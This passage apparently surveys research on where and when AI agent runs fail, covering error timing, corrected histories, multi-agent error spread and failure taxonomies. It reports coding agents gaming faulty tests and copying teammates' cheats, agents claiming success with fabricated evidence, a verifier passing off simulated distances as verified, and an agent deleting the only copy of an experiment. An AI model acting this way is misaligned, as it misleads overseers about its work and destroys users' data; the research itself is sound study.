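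The gap between successful and failed runs appears late, but this is weak evidence against early mistakes because the score records only which tools an agent used, not what it did with them. An agent that opens the wrong file with the right tool keeps a perfect score. Also, after two or three calls every run overlaps only slightly with the usual set of tools, so the scores of successful and failed runs can't differ much yet. Lee calls leaving the usual path a cause of failure, but only observed these runs and did not intervene in them. An agent may try unusual tools because it has already hit a problem, so leaving the path could be a symptom. Lee proposes testing this directly by copying a run when it is three-quarters complete, steering one copy back towards the usual tools and comparing the results. Lee also claims that restarting the lowest-scoring third of runs at that point would raise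 their success rate by 8.8 points, but this figure is calculated from past runs.

In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) experimentally altered an agent's history in ALFWorld. They stopped runs a quarter or half of the way through and inserted one to three failed actions, each with its error message. The failed actions changed nothing in the simulated house and did not use up any of the agent's remaining actions. For comparison, they inserted the same number of neutral turns, matched in length.

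Three failed actions lowered the success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points, and three neutral turns lowered it by nearly 6. About two-thirds of the drop therefore came from the added length. Across all the comparisons, failed actions lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did. This small difference is the closest counterpart to self-conditioning in a task with an environment.

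It is also far smaller than the difference between ordinary runs with and without failed actions. Qwen3-8B completed 40.1 per cent of its ALFWorld runs when the history contained no failed actions, but 6.7 per cent when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40 per cent of it. The comparison is rough, because those histories often contain more failed text than three short turns do. Still, a good part of the 33-point gap probably reflects harder tasks and agents that were already stuck.

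### When the record is clean but the world is not

In the running sum, the total exists only in the text, so correcting the text removes the error completely. An agent's mistakes also leave files, database entries and messages outside that text. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent's history doesn't match the state of its environment.

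Their first experiment used a planning task in which an agent fills a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up the right entry for each slot and saving it. They collected 319 moments at which an agent had saved a wrong entry, restored the exact state of the run at each one, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The score was the share of the next few unfinished slots, usually including the wrong one, that ended up correct.

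A note that identified the mistake and gave the right entry raised this share to 66 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for an empty note of the same length. When the researchers instead edited the history to show the agent saving the right entry, while the grid still held the wrong one, the share fell to 44 per cent, from 50 per cent with the unedited history. Both edits gave the new model the right answer, but the false record also showed the work as already done. Pakhomov and colleagues think this may be why it lowered the share, but they leave the explanation open because the edits also differed in other ways, such as whether the information came from the user or from the agent's own past actions.

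The second experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications. After an agent had changed a database, the researchers varied whether the confirmation message in the history reported success or failure, and whether the change was actually in the database. When the change was missing, a success message lowered the completion rate to 28 per cent, from 45 per cent with a failure message. When the change was present, a success message raised the rate to 49 per cent, from 38 per cent with a failure message.

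These results suggest keeping an accurate account of any mistake whose effects remain, including when a harness shortens the history. Self-conditioning alone would suggest hiding an agent's mistakes from it. The results also qualify the finding that thinking removes self-conditioning, because recent models still act on a false record when it concerns something they would otherwise have to check.

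### Copying another agent's cheat

An agent's input can contain other agents' errors as well as its own. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies one such error, in which a coding agent writes code to pass a test rather than to solve the problem. In 17 preregistered experiments, agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. A developer who scored only the visible tests would count the runs that cheated as successes.

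Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, each agent could read a file of its teammates' earlier submissions, with those that passed the visible tests labelled "accepted". Even in the first round, when this file was empty, 33 per cent of team agents cheated. Vaid traced most of this to a sentence in the team instructions explaining that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents' instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when theirs left it out.

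Once cheats appeared in the file, they spread. In the teams, 94 per cent of agents that saw an accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. That comparison is partly observational, because an agent was more likely to see a cheat if its problem was easy to cheat on. Vaid removed this difficulty by writing the file's contents in advance and varying the number of accepted cheats:

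| Model | Cheated after seeing none | After one | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. The tendency to copy therefore depends heavily on the model, although Vaid tested only one Anthropic model.

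GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of copying the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line in the file said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read them still cheated. Agents seem to treat approval as permission, but even from a rejected cheat, the next agent can learn how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass.

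One experiment comes close to testing self-conditioning. Vaid showed agents the same accepted cheat either as a teammate's work or as their own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied the cheat when it was presented as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied it when it was presented as their own. Later behaviour also depended on what stayed in the input. When the same conversation continued with a new problem, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

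Vaid also placed a single cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours and nothing carried an "accepted" label. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule despite the cheat planted among them, so the spread evidently depends on the problem. Every experiment used programming problems with a faulty test, so these rates can't be assumed to apply to ordinary teamwork.

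### Errors passed along a chain of agents

Many systems divide a task among several agents that read one another's messages. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into six such arrangements, including chains, debates and majority votes, as they answered questions that require combining facts from several documents. Factual errors in the agents' shared input lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the underlying model. The same kind of error in one agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. Part of the difference is that more agents read a shared error, but a shared error also leaves no agent with a correct version that could be used to correct the others.

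Yu and colleagues manipulated the errors and then used a fitted model, called REPA, to predict how far they would spread. They ran each question with and without the inserted error, and another language model scored how much each agent's input and output had changed. For each agent, REPA estimates two relations from these pairs of runs:

change in input = A × (change in the source and in earlier agents' messages)

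change in output = M × (change in input)

A and M are tables of numbers because REPA tracks four kinds of change, such as factual errors and irrelevant material. In a simpler example with only one kind, three agents work in a chain and pass on 80, 50 and 50 per cent of any change that reaches them. A change of size 1 then ends as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.2. If the third agent also reads the first agent's message directly, it receives 0.4 from the second agent and 0.8 from the first. It passes on half of the total, or 0.6, so the extra connection triples the final change.

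REPA ranked conditions by how much it predicted the final answers would change, and this ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured one. A regression that predicted the final output directly from the inserted error, ignoring the agents in between, reached 0.47. REPA was only slightly better than the regression at predicting the size of the changes. REPA predicts changes in content, which are not always errors, since an agent may respond to a false statement by correcting it.

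The same calculation can help locate a fault. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's function and tried to identify that agent. Choosing the agent whose work had changed most was correct in only 43 per cent of cases, because later agents inherit changes from earlier ones. REPA, which subtracts the change an agent would be expected to inherit, was correct in 77 per cent.

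## When errors begin in failed runs, and how long they stay hidden

Inserting an error into a run shows what it does to later steps, but not when agents make such errors by themselves. For that, somebody has to read failed runs and date the errors in them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, did this for agents that work in a command-line terminal. (Their study is separate from Zhao's work on hazards.)

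The runs come from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark whose automatic tests check only the final state of the machine. The seven models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Devstral 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 Instruct, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder 480B. Most of them now have successors. Each model ran in the MiniSWE, OpenHands and Terminus2 harnesses. The analysis covers 89 tasks and 1,794 runs, of which 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then read each failed run independently and settled their disagreements by discussion.

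### Three dates for one failure

The annotators marked up to three steps in each failed run. One is the decisive error, which may come after other errors. Another is lock-in, the step after which they saw no successful recovery. The third is the first visible sign of trouble, such as an error message, though some runs never show any sign.

Two intervals follow from these dates. The fix window runs from the decisive error to lock-in, and the observability lag runs from lock-in to the first visible sign. In the paper's schematic example, the agent makes the decisive error at step 4 and tries to recover until step 7, when the run locks in. A check exposes the problem at step 14. The fix window is 3 steps and the lag is 7, so the error stays hidden for 10 steps in all. (The lag can also be negative, because a warning sometimes appears while the run is still recoverable.)

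In a real run from the study, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, and the agent took the silence for success, though it was still in the wrong folder. The annotators put lock-in at step 6, when the agent set up a branch and began building in that folder. It wrote every page there without an error message until step 23, when Git, the version-control program, replied that this was not a repository. (Git normally prints the same complaint for the commands at step 6, so the silence there is a little puzzling.)

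A person reading that message at step 23 could probably have moved the finished pages into the repository with a command or two. Lock-in at step 6 therefore means only that this agent did not recover after that step.

### Early errors and short fix windows

The decisive error came at a median step of 7, lock-in at about 12, and the first visible sign, in runs that had one, at about 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error typically came about a quarter of the way through.

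It is tempting to subtract 7 from 12 and conclude that agents usually have five steps in which to recover. In fact the median fix window was one step. Medians don't subtract, as three invented runs show:

| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Fix window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | step 2 | step 14 | 12 steps |
| B | step 7 | step 8 | 1 step |
| C | step 12 | step 12 | 0 steps |
| Median | step 7 | step 12 | 1 step |

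The real windows varied about as widely. In 39 per cent of failed runs, lock-in came at the same step as the decisive error, while in 239 runs (20 per cent) the agent had more than ten steps to recover.

The median can be early even if the first steps are no riskier than later ones. If an agent had a 10 per cent chance of making its decisive error at each step, half of these errors would occur by step 7 and the average would be step 10. The observed average was 11.9. Early onset is therefore roughly what we would expect if the risk were constant, and it doesn't show whether the risk rises or falls during a run.

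### What the decisive errors were

The annotators gave each decisive error one cause:

| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Unverified assumption about the task or environment | 30.7% |
| Missing knowledge of the subject or a tool | 24.0% |
| Explicit requirement ignored or forgotten | 14.9% |
| Reasonable strategy, badly carried out | 8.8% |
| Obstacle outside the agent's control | 8.8% |
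| Output or error message misread | 4.4% |
| Contrary evidence ignored | 4.1% |
| Action before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

Zhao and colleagues classify the assumptions, ignored requirements, misreadings, ignored evidence and premature actions as "epistemic" errors, in which the agent had the information it needed, or could have got it, but did not use it properly. These make up 57.9 per cent of the total.

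One of their examples shows how small such an error can be. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder at a given location, and its first command failed because the machine didn't have sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights. The agent inferred that it lacked permission and eventually created the folder somewhere else. But the output of its second command was evidence that it did have permission. That command was written to create the folder and then, only if that succeeded, run an instruction that used sudo. It produced the same error about sudo, which meant that the folder had been created.

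The scheme has no category for a vague or mistaken instruction, so these figures can't show how often the prompt was at fault. Even the 14.9 per cent for ignored requirements covers only requirements stated in the task.

### After the error

Agents made errors in successful runs as well as failed ones. In 71 per cent of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered, taking a median of 5 steps. Failed attempts at recovery lasted a median of 12 steps.

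Warnings appeared in 74 per cent of successful runs and 72 per cent of failed ones. Agents responded to at least one warning in 92 per cent of the successful runs, but did so before lock-in in only 37 per cent of the failed ones. Part of this gap probably arises because a successful run has no lock-in, so the agent has the whole run to respond, whereas half of the failed runs locked in within a step of the decisive error.

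Few agents stopped once a run had locked in. The annotators classified each failed run by what the agent mostly did afterwards:

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that couldn't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
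| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents that misdiagnosed the problem wasted the most steps, because each repair looked reasonable and led to another. Fabrication also occurred alongside the other behaviours, and appeared in 26 per cent of failed runs overall. In 84 per cent of these cases it began at or after lock-in, so it was usually a response to failure rather than its cause. This also makes an agent's own report of success least reliable in failed runs, where a developer most needs it to be accurate.

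Success rates ranged from 19 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro in MiniSWE to 45 per cent for GPT-5 in OpenHands. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 40 per cent in Terminus2, so the harness alone could make a large difference. Epistemic errors were the largest group in all 21 combinations of model and harness, with shares from 44 per cent (Qwen3 Coder in OpenHands) to 80 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4 in Terminus2).

### Do errors begin early in other kinds of work?

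Rahman and colleagues, whose figures on bunched errors appeared earlier, also marked the first mistake in each run. They counted a step as a mistake only if the agent committed itself to something, the evidence available at that point already showed it to be wrong, and it led away from any solution. In their published benchmark, first mistakes fell at different points in different kinds of work:

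| Work | Runs with a mistake | Median length | Median first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 306 | 23 steps | step 14 |
| Computer use in a terminal | 541 | 24 steps | step 7 |
| Bioinformatics | 38 | 9.5 steps | step 2.5 |

The terminal figure equals the median that Zhao and colleagues found, but it isn't independent confirmation because both teams took many of their terminal runs from the same public collection, CodeTracer. In software engineering runs, the first mistake typically came more than halfway through. The definition of a mistake may explain some of that delay, since it excludes passive reading and coding agents spend many of their opening steps reading files.

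The two teams also disagree about how often a failure has a single decisive error. Zhao and colleagues identified one, and when it occurred, in every failed run. Rahman and colleagues' annotators found no single decisive mistake in about 43 per cent of failures overall and in half of software engineering failures. They also found a mistake in only 23 per cent of the successful terminal runs, compared with 71 per cent in the other study. Because the studies' material overlaps so much, the most likely reason for these differences is that the teams defined "error" differently.

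Rahman and colleagues found that in 38.5 per cent of runs with a mistake, the agent never acknowledged the first one. When agents did notice it, an error message had usually prompted them, and they caught it unprompted in only about one run in seven. In about 84 per cent of failed software and terminal runs, the final step was correct when judged by itself. This is consistent with the finding that most failed runs produce a visible sign, because the sign may come and go long before the end.

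Noticing their first mistake barely helped agents solve the task. In software engineering, they solved it in 76 per cent of runs whether or not they had noticed. In terminal work, they solved it in 18 per cent of runs when they had noticed and 16 per cent when they had not. These comparisons rely on language models to judge what the agent had noticed, but they suggest that getting help from the environment in finding a working repair matters more than noticing the mistake.

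Some errors stay hidden because the run succeeds. In one case, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. Two language models judged the solved runs, and one found an irreversible, destructive action in 3 of them, while the other found one in 14.

The pattern is different in research tasks, where an agent searches the web and assembles an answer. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 2,790 runs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two harnesses. They divided each run into spans, which are stretches of work towards one local goal. Language models proposed labels, and experts checked them. In failed runs, first errors were concentrated at both the beginning and the end.

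The late cluster makes sense given the types of span that contained errors. Experts marked only 2.9 per cent of search spans as errors, compared with 60.5 per cent of the spans in which the agent chose between candidate answers and 51.8 per cent of those in which it wrote the final answer. An agent can search competently for most of a run and then settle on an answer that its evidence doesn't support.

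But an agent can also commit to an answer at the start of a run. One question asked for the total points in a snooker match identified only by clues about the players' scores and careers. In the first of eight spans, the agent picked the 2021 UK Championship final without checking it against all the clues. In the seventh, it used the winner's first professional year to satisfy a clue about the loser. That mismatch is easy to see, but by then the agent had spent five spans gathering facts about the wrong match.

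Errors therefore begin early in failed terminal runs, less clearly so in failed software engineering runs, and in only some failed research runs. Of the successful runs, 36.9 per cent contained at least one error; the terminal study also found errors in successful runs.

### Testing hindsight by restarting the agent

All these timings come from people who could read the whole run. Zhao and colleagues' annotators agreed very closely on the three steps (weighted kappa of at least 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), but both started from the same draft by a language model, which probably raised their agreement. Annotators can also agree on a step that made no difference to the outcome.

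Seeing no recovery in a failed run is also weak evidence that recovery was impossible. Suppose an agent in a certain state still has a 40 per cent chance of completing the task. About 60 of every 100 runs that reach this state will fail, and an annotator who reads one of those failures may well mark it as already bound to fail, because a single run can't show how often others succeed from the same state.

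Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, directly measured an agent's chance of success at intermediate steps of failed runs. They ran a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, eight times on each of 150 software tasks and selected failed runs from tasks that it solved between two and six times. For 47 of these runs, they rebuilt the state of the machine at many intermediate steps and let the agent continue from each one, about 331 times per run. The share of continuations that succeed from a step estimates the chance of success there. The decisive step is the one where this chance drops most, and the point of no return is the step from which they could be 95 per cent confident that it stayed below 15 per cent.

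In one run, the agent's chance of success was about 28 per cent (9 of 32 continuations) until a file search at step 6 led it towards the wrong part of the program. None of the 32 continuations after that step succeeded. The search was an ordinary command and led to no error message.

Errors still begin early under this test. The median decisive step came 28 per cent of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. For a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, the median was 27 per cent over 60 failed runs. The point of no return followed the decisive step by a median of six steps, compared with the one-step fix window in the terminal study. The tasks and agents differ, but a longer window is what one would expect if annotators tend to place the point of no return too early.

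Estimates of the exact step are much less reliable. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure on the measured curves, it recovered the exact decisive step only 28 per cent of the time. They also had a person label some of the runs under Rahman and colleagues' rules, and the chance of success did not fall at 5 of the 10 labelled steps that they tested. Language models did no better as labellers: the chance of success did not fall at 64 of their 95 labelled steps. Ten steps from one annotator are too few for a firm rate, but they show that a plausible first mistake may not have reduced the agent's chance of success.

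Each continuation from a restart had only the steps left over from the original run, and 31 per cent of continuations used them all. Some of the late decline in the chance of success is therefore due to a shortage of steps rather than a mistake.

Another weakness of the terminal study is that it left out many runs. Of 5,040 planned runs, 1,197 crashed, timed out or otherwise failed to finish, and requiring complete sets removed 151 of the 240 tasks. Runs in which an agent loops until time runs out may therefore be missing. If errors in such runs often begin late, or stay hidden longer than in other runs, the published medians are too low.

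### Separating hard tasks from bad runs

Shen and colleagues excluded tasks that the agent never solved, because if the agent had no chance of completing a task, no single step caused the failure. Annotators who have only one failed run will still mark an error in such a task, so some early "decisive errors" may be signs that the task was too hard from the start.

Task difficulty can also reverse a comparison between failed and successful runs. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) found that failed coding runs were longer than successful ones, by between 12.6 and 82.5 per cent for two widely used harnesses. A developer might conclude from this that a long run is going wrong.

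Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found the same pattern within each of 19 coding agents, over 9,374 runs on the same 500 tasks. But hard tasks take longer and fail more often, so long runs would tend to fail more often even if length did no harm. When they compared runs on the same task, for the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 63 per cent of these tasks.

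That comparison removes one confound but introduces another, which is differences between agents. Each agent attempted each task once, so the successful and failed runs on a task came from different agents, and better agents may work more thoroughly. Agents that waited longer before their first edit also solved more tasks overall, but this too could be because they used stronger models rather than because they waited.

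Some failures are short because the agent settles on a wrong reading early and never revisits it. *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a study of 1,000 coding runs, finds a weak link (a correlation of −0.26) between shorter runs and tasks on which an agent submits a wrong answer all five times. The five wrong answers closely resembled one another, so the error recurred from run to run even though no single run showed a sign of it.

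The problem persists in newer models. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,500 coding runs with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. Patterns that look like trouble, such as repeated searching, mainly indicated that a task was difficult.

Holding both the task and the model fixed requires repeated runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses them to measure how early a failing run begins to look different from a successful one. Its metric, AUROC, is the chance that a predictor gives a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

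In one example, the same agent attempted two tasks ten times each and solved one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores the content of the runs and gives every attempt its task's failure rate. Of the 100 pairs of a failed and a successful run, it ranks 81 correctly and ties on 18, which gives a score of 0.9 when ties count as half. Within either task it scores 0.5, which is chance. On a collection of 80,036 coding runs, a predictor of this kind scored 0.945 overall and was again no better than chance within tasks.

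Predictors based on the run itself got little information from its early steps. For three Llama 3 models, the score within tasks was 0.52 after two turns, 0.54 after five and 0.65 after twenty. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed at about 0.5 for the first twenty turns. These predictors used surface features such as message lengths, error words and repetition, so the early steps may still contain errors that a careful reader would recognise.

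This result affects how to read the terminal study, because its comparisons of recovery times and responses to warnings pool different tasks, and failed runs come disproportionately from hard ones. An agent may take 12 steps on a failed repair because it handles errors badly, or because errors in that task are hard to repair. Running the same agent several times on each task, and marking errors in the successful runs too, would help separate these explanations.

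## What failed runs are blamed on: instructions, decisions, tools or harness

A prompt that leaves out a requirement may do no harm until the agent reaches the part of the task where the requirement matters, so knowing that an agent went wrong at step 7 doesn't show whether its instructions were at fault. The terminal study had no category for faulty instructions. Two studies of multi-agent systems do seem to have one, but their figures appear to conflict. One attributes 4 per cent of failures to specification, and the other puts 44 per cent under a heading formerly called "specification issues".

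### Where errors entered 95 failed runs

The lower figure comes from Wang and colleagues, who traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Eighty-eight of the runs belong to Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at research questions. Of these, 29 are by Magentic-One, in which a lead agent called the orchestrator directs a web surfer and other specialists. The other 59 are by CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a new team of "experts" for each question. The remaining seven come from a mixed collection of other systems.

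For each run, the annotator looked for the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure, and gave it one kind:

| Kind of origin | Meaning | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | The agent had adequate information and chose wrongly | 40 | 42% |
| Fabrication | The agent asserted a fact, result or check that it had never obtained | 25 | 26% |
| Misread observation | The agent misread or dropped something in its input | 10 | 11% |
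| Coordination | A handoff between agents went wrong | 8 | 8% |
| Interface | The connection to a tool was at fault | 7 | 7% |
| Specification | The task description was defective from the start, and the agent could not have known | 4 | 4% |
| Environment | An external system was at fault | 1 | 1% |

On these figures, most errors arise during the run, but seldom in what the environment returns. In 75 of the 95 runs (79 per cent), the error originated in something a model wrote, even though its input was good enough for it to do better.

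The origins were early, at a median of 18 per cent of the way through the Who&When runs. In 40 of the 88 runs, the origin was the step that Who&When's human annotators had marked as decisive. In 37 it was earlier, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the decisive step only acted on it. In the other 11 it was later, and most of these runs contained an early mistake that the agents repaired, followed by a different one that they didn't.

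In 68 of the 95 runs (72 per cent), something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in 7 runs. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

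An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and 34 runs included some response, usually a retry or a new plan. None of these responses removed the error completely. A new plan typically changed the next action but still relied on the same false assumption, so the error came back in another form.

That last result probably understates how often agents recover from errors, because the sample contains only failed runs. If a response had removed the error completely, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The terminal study found at least one repaired error in 71 per cent of successful runs.

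The labels also need checking. Claude, Anthropic's LLM, did all the annotation, with a separate instance reading each run, and Wang and colleagues did not measure its agreement with human annotators. Claude rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 96 records it completed (one of which turned out not to be a failed answer). Assigning the kind of error was the hardest part of the protocol, and Wang and colleagues expect a human check to change some of these labels. A wrong decision and a misread observation can be hard to tell apart when the only evidence is the agent's next action. The small share of failures blamed on specification is probably more reliable than the split between the larger kinds, but it is imprecise because it rests on only four runs.

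### A crash that looked like an agent's mistake

Wang and colleagues repeatedly found the same ending when annotating the Magentic-One runs. The orchestrator regularly calls its model to update a record of the team's progress. The model provider's content filter, which blocks requests it classes as harmful, rejected one of these calls and returned an error. The error stopped the orchestrator, and the experiment script then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

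A search of the whole collection found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45 per cent) and in none of the 126 CaptainAgent runs. In 25 of the 26, the script supplied the answer. Who&When attributes 4 of these 25 failures to the orchestrator and the other 21 to other agents, usually the web surfer. The search matches fixed text, so this finding doesn't depend on Claude's judgement.

The human labels may still be partly right, since a web surfer can make a serious mistake long before a filter ends the run. But when a run stops this way, we can't tell whether the team would have recovered. The same doubt applies to the table of origins, which records the earliest error even where the harness cut the run short. About 16 of the 95 runs ended with an answer from the script. If the crash caused all of them to fail, the harness would account for at least 17 per cent of the failures.

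### What "specification" covers in MAST

The higher figure comes from MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Experts read runs from several multi-agent systems and refined the definitions until their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.88). An LLM judge, whose agreement with the experts was 0.77, then helped extend the labels to 1,642 runs.

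| Category | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues (44.2%) | Repeats steps | 15.7% |
| | Doesn't know when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeys the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Loses the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeys its role specification | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifts off the task | 7.4% |
| | Fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
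| | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholds information | 0.8% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Verifies incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Verifies incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stops too early | 6.2% |

These are shares of all the labels, since one run can show several modes.

An earlier version of the paper called the first category "specification issues". *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes that name, along with the earlier share of 41.77 per cent. A reader who sees only the old name could easily conclude that four in ten failures come from badly written prompts.

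The five failure modes in this category don't support that reading. Only two involve instructions, and they account for 13.3 of the 44.2 percentage points. In both, the problem is that the agent breaks an instruction, not that the instruction is wrong. The other 30.9 points come from agents that repeat themselves, don't know when to stop or lose track of the conversation.

Bad wording may well contribute to these failures. An agent may keep going because nobody told it what "finished" means. Cemri and colleagues say an agent may disobey its specification because of the design of the system's roles and workflow, a poor prompt from the user, or the limits of the underlying model. One of their examples tests the wording. They asked ChatDev, a team of agents modelled on a software company, for a version of Wordle with a new word each day, and it wrote a program with a fixed list of words. When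 they asked again and explicitly ruled out a fixed list, ChatDev produced another one, along with some new errors. Cemri and colleagues blame the system's design in this case, although a single example can't exclude the model's limits as the cause.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows*, object that MAST mostly records symptoms. For example, a developer who learns that an agent repeated a step, MAST's most common failure mode, still doesn't know what to fix. The objection explains much of the gap between 44 and 4 per cent. This can be checked because Wang and colleagues also gave their 95 runs MAST labels. "Disobeys the task specification" applied to 49 runs (52 per cent), of which 23 began with a wrong decision and 15 with a fabrication. The same annotator found a defective task description, the other sense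 of a "specification" failure, in only four of the 95 runs (4 per cent).

### Incorrect verification and its five origins

The difference between a symptom and an origin matters most when somebody has to choose a repair. Wang and colleagues found that a verifier had approved something wrong in 44 of the 95 runs, and that these runs had five kinds of origin. Suppose that a team has to list the gyms near a certain museum, and that its verifier approves a wrong list. The examples below are invented, apart from the distances, which follow the real case of the "simulated" ones:

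| Origin | Runs | What might have happened | What the verifier needed to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 16 | The team searched one directory that omits small gyms | Another source, not the same search results |
| Fabrication | 16 | An agent made up the distances | Where each distance came from |
| Corrupted handoff | 6 | The manager asked its team for gyms in the whole city | The user's original question |
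| Misread observation | 4 | An agent read miles as kilometres | The page that the agent had read |
| Defective brief | 2 | The city has two museums of that name | Which museum the user meant |

A developer who knows only that verification failed might add "check the answer carefully" to the verifier's prompt. That could help with the made-up distances, but not with the corrupted handoff if the verifier never sees the user's question, because the list may be a good answer to the question that the manager passed on. To catch that error, the harness would have to include the original question in the verifier's input.

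The same cause can also lead to many different failure labels. Poor early planning was among the three most common origins for all ten MAST modes that appeared in at least five runs. A developer therefore can't infer a failure's cause from its label, or the reverse.

### What counts as a prompt error?

Even the 4 per cent figure depends on a narrow definition. In 10 of the 95 runs, CaptainAgent's manager gave its team a garbled question or a different one, so the experts had wrong instructions from their first step, although the user's request was fine. Wang and colleagues treat these mainly as coordination errors. Counting every run that went wrong during task setup gives 13 of 95, or 14 per cent.

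The choice of runs also keeps the figure low. Who&When takes its questions from benchmarks, which are designed to give every question one checkable answer. The requests and instructions that agents receive elsewhere are rarely written as carefully.

Ma and colleagues studied ordinary instructions and reached a different conclusion. They collected 307 failures from ten workflows on Dify and Coze, two platforms where people build agent systems by connecting ready-made blocks and writing a prompt for each block that uses a model. Three experts labelled the causes and discussed their disagreements. The two most frequent causes were poor prompt design and limits in the model's knowledge or reasoning.

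The two studies could classify the same run differently. In one example from Ma and colleagues, a travel workflow produced a plan that broke the user's time limits. The user traced the fault back through seven blocks to a planning agent that had ignored travel time when it split up the task. Its prompt didn't say what to consider when splitting a task, and adding a sentence about feasibility fixed the problem. Ma and colleagues count this as a prompt error, but under the other study's protocol it would probably count as a wrong decision, since the time limits were there for the agent to read.

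Annotators can agree on what happened in a failed run and still disagree about how much the agent should have worked out for itself. If a user leaves out a detail and the model makes one up, an annotator could blame either the user or the model. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes NoisyToolBench, a benchmark of ambiguous requests in which models tended to make up plausible values for missing details when they could have asked. *TRAIL* (2025), an error taxonomy, names ambiguous prompts as a common reason why agents misunderstand a task, but classifies the misunderstanding as a decision-making error. Its count of decision errors would therefore include some prompt errors.

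A better prompt can also prevent an error that the old prompt didn't cause. Wang and colleagues judged that "task contracts", which fix goals, limits and acceptance criteria before the run starts, would have addressed 64 of the 95 errors, though only four runs had a defective task description. In the renamed-account run, a rule against editing user accounts would have been such a contract. These judgements come from reading the runs, and nobody reran the agents with the contracts in place.

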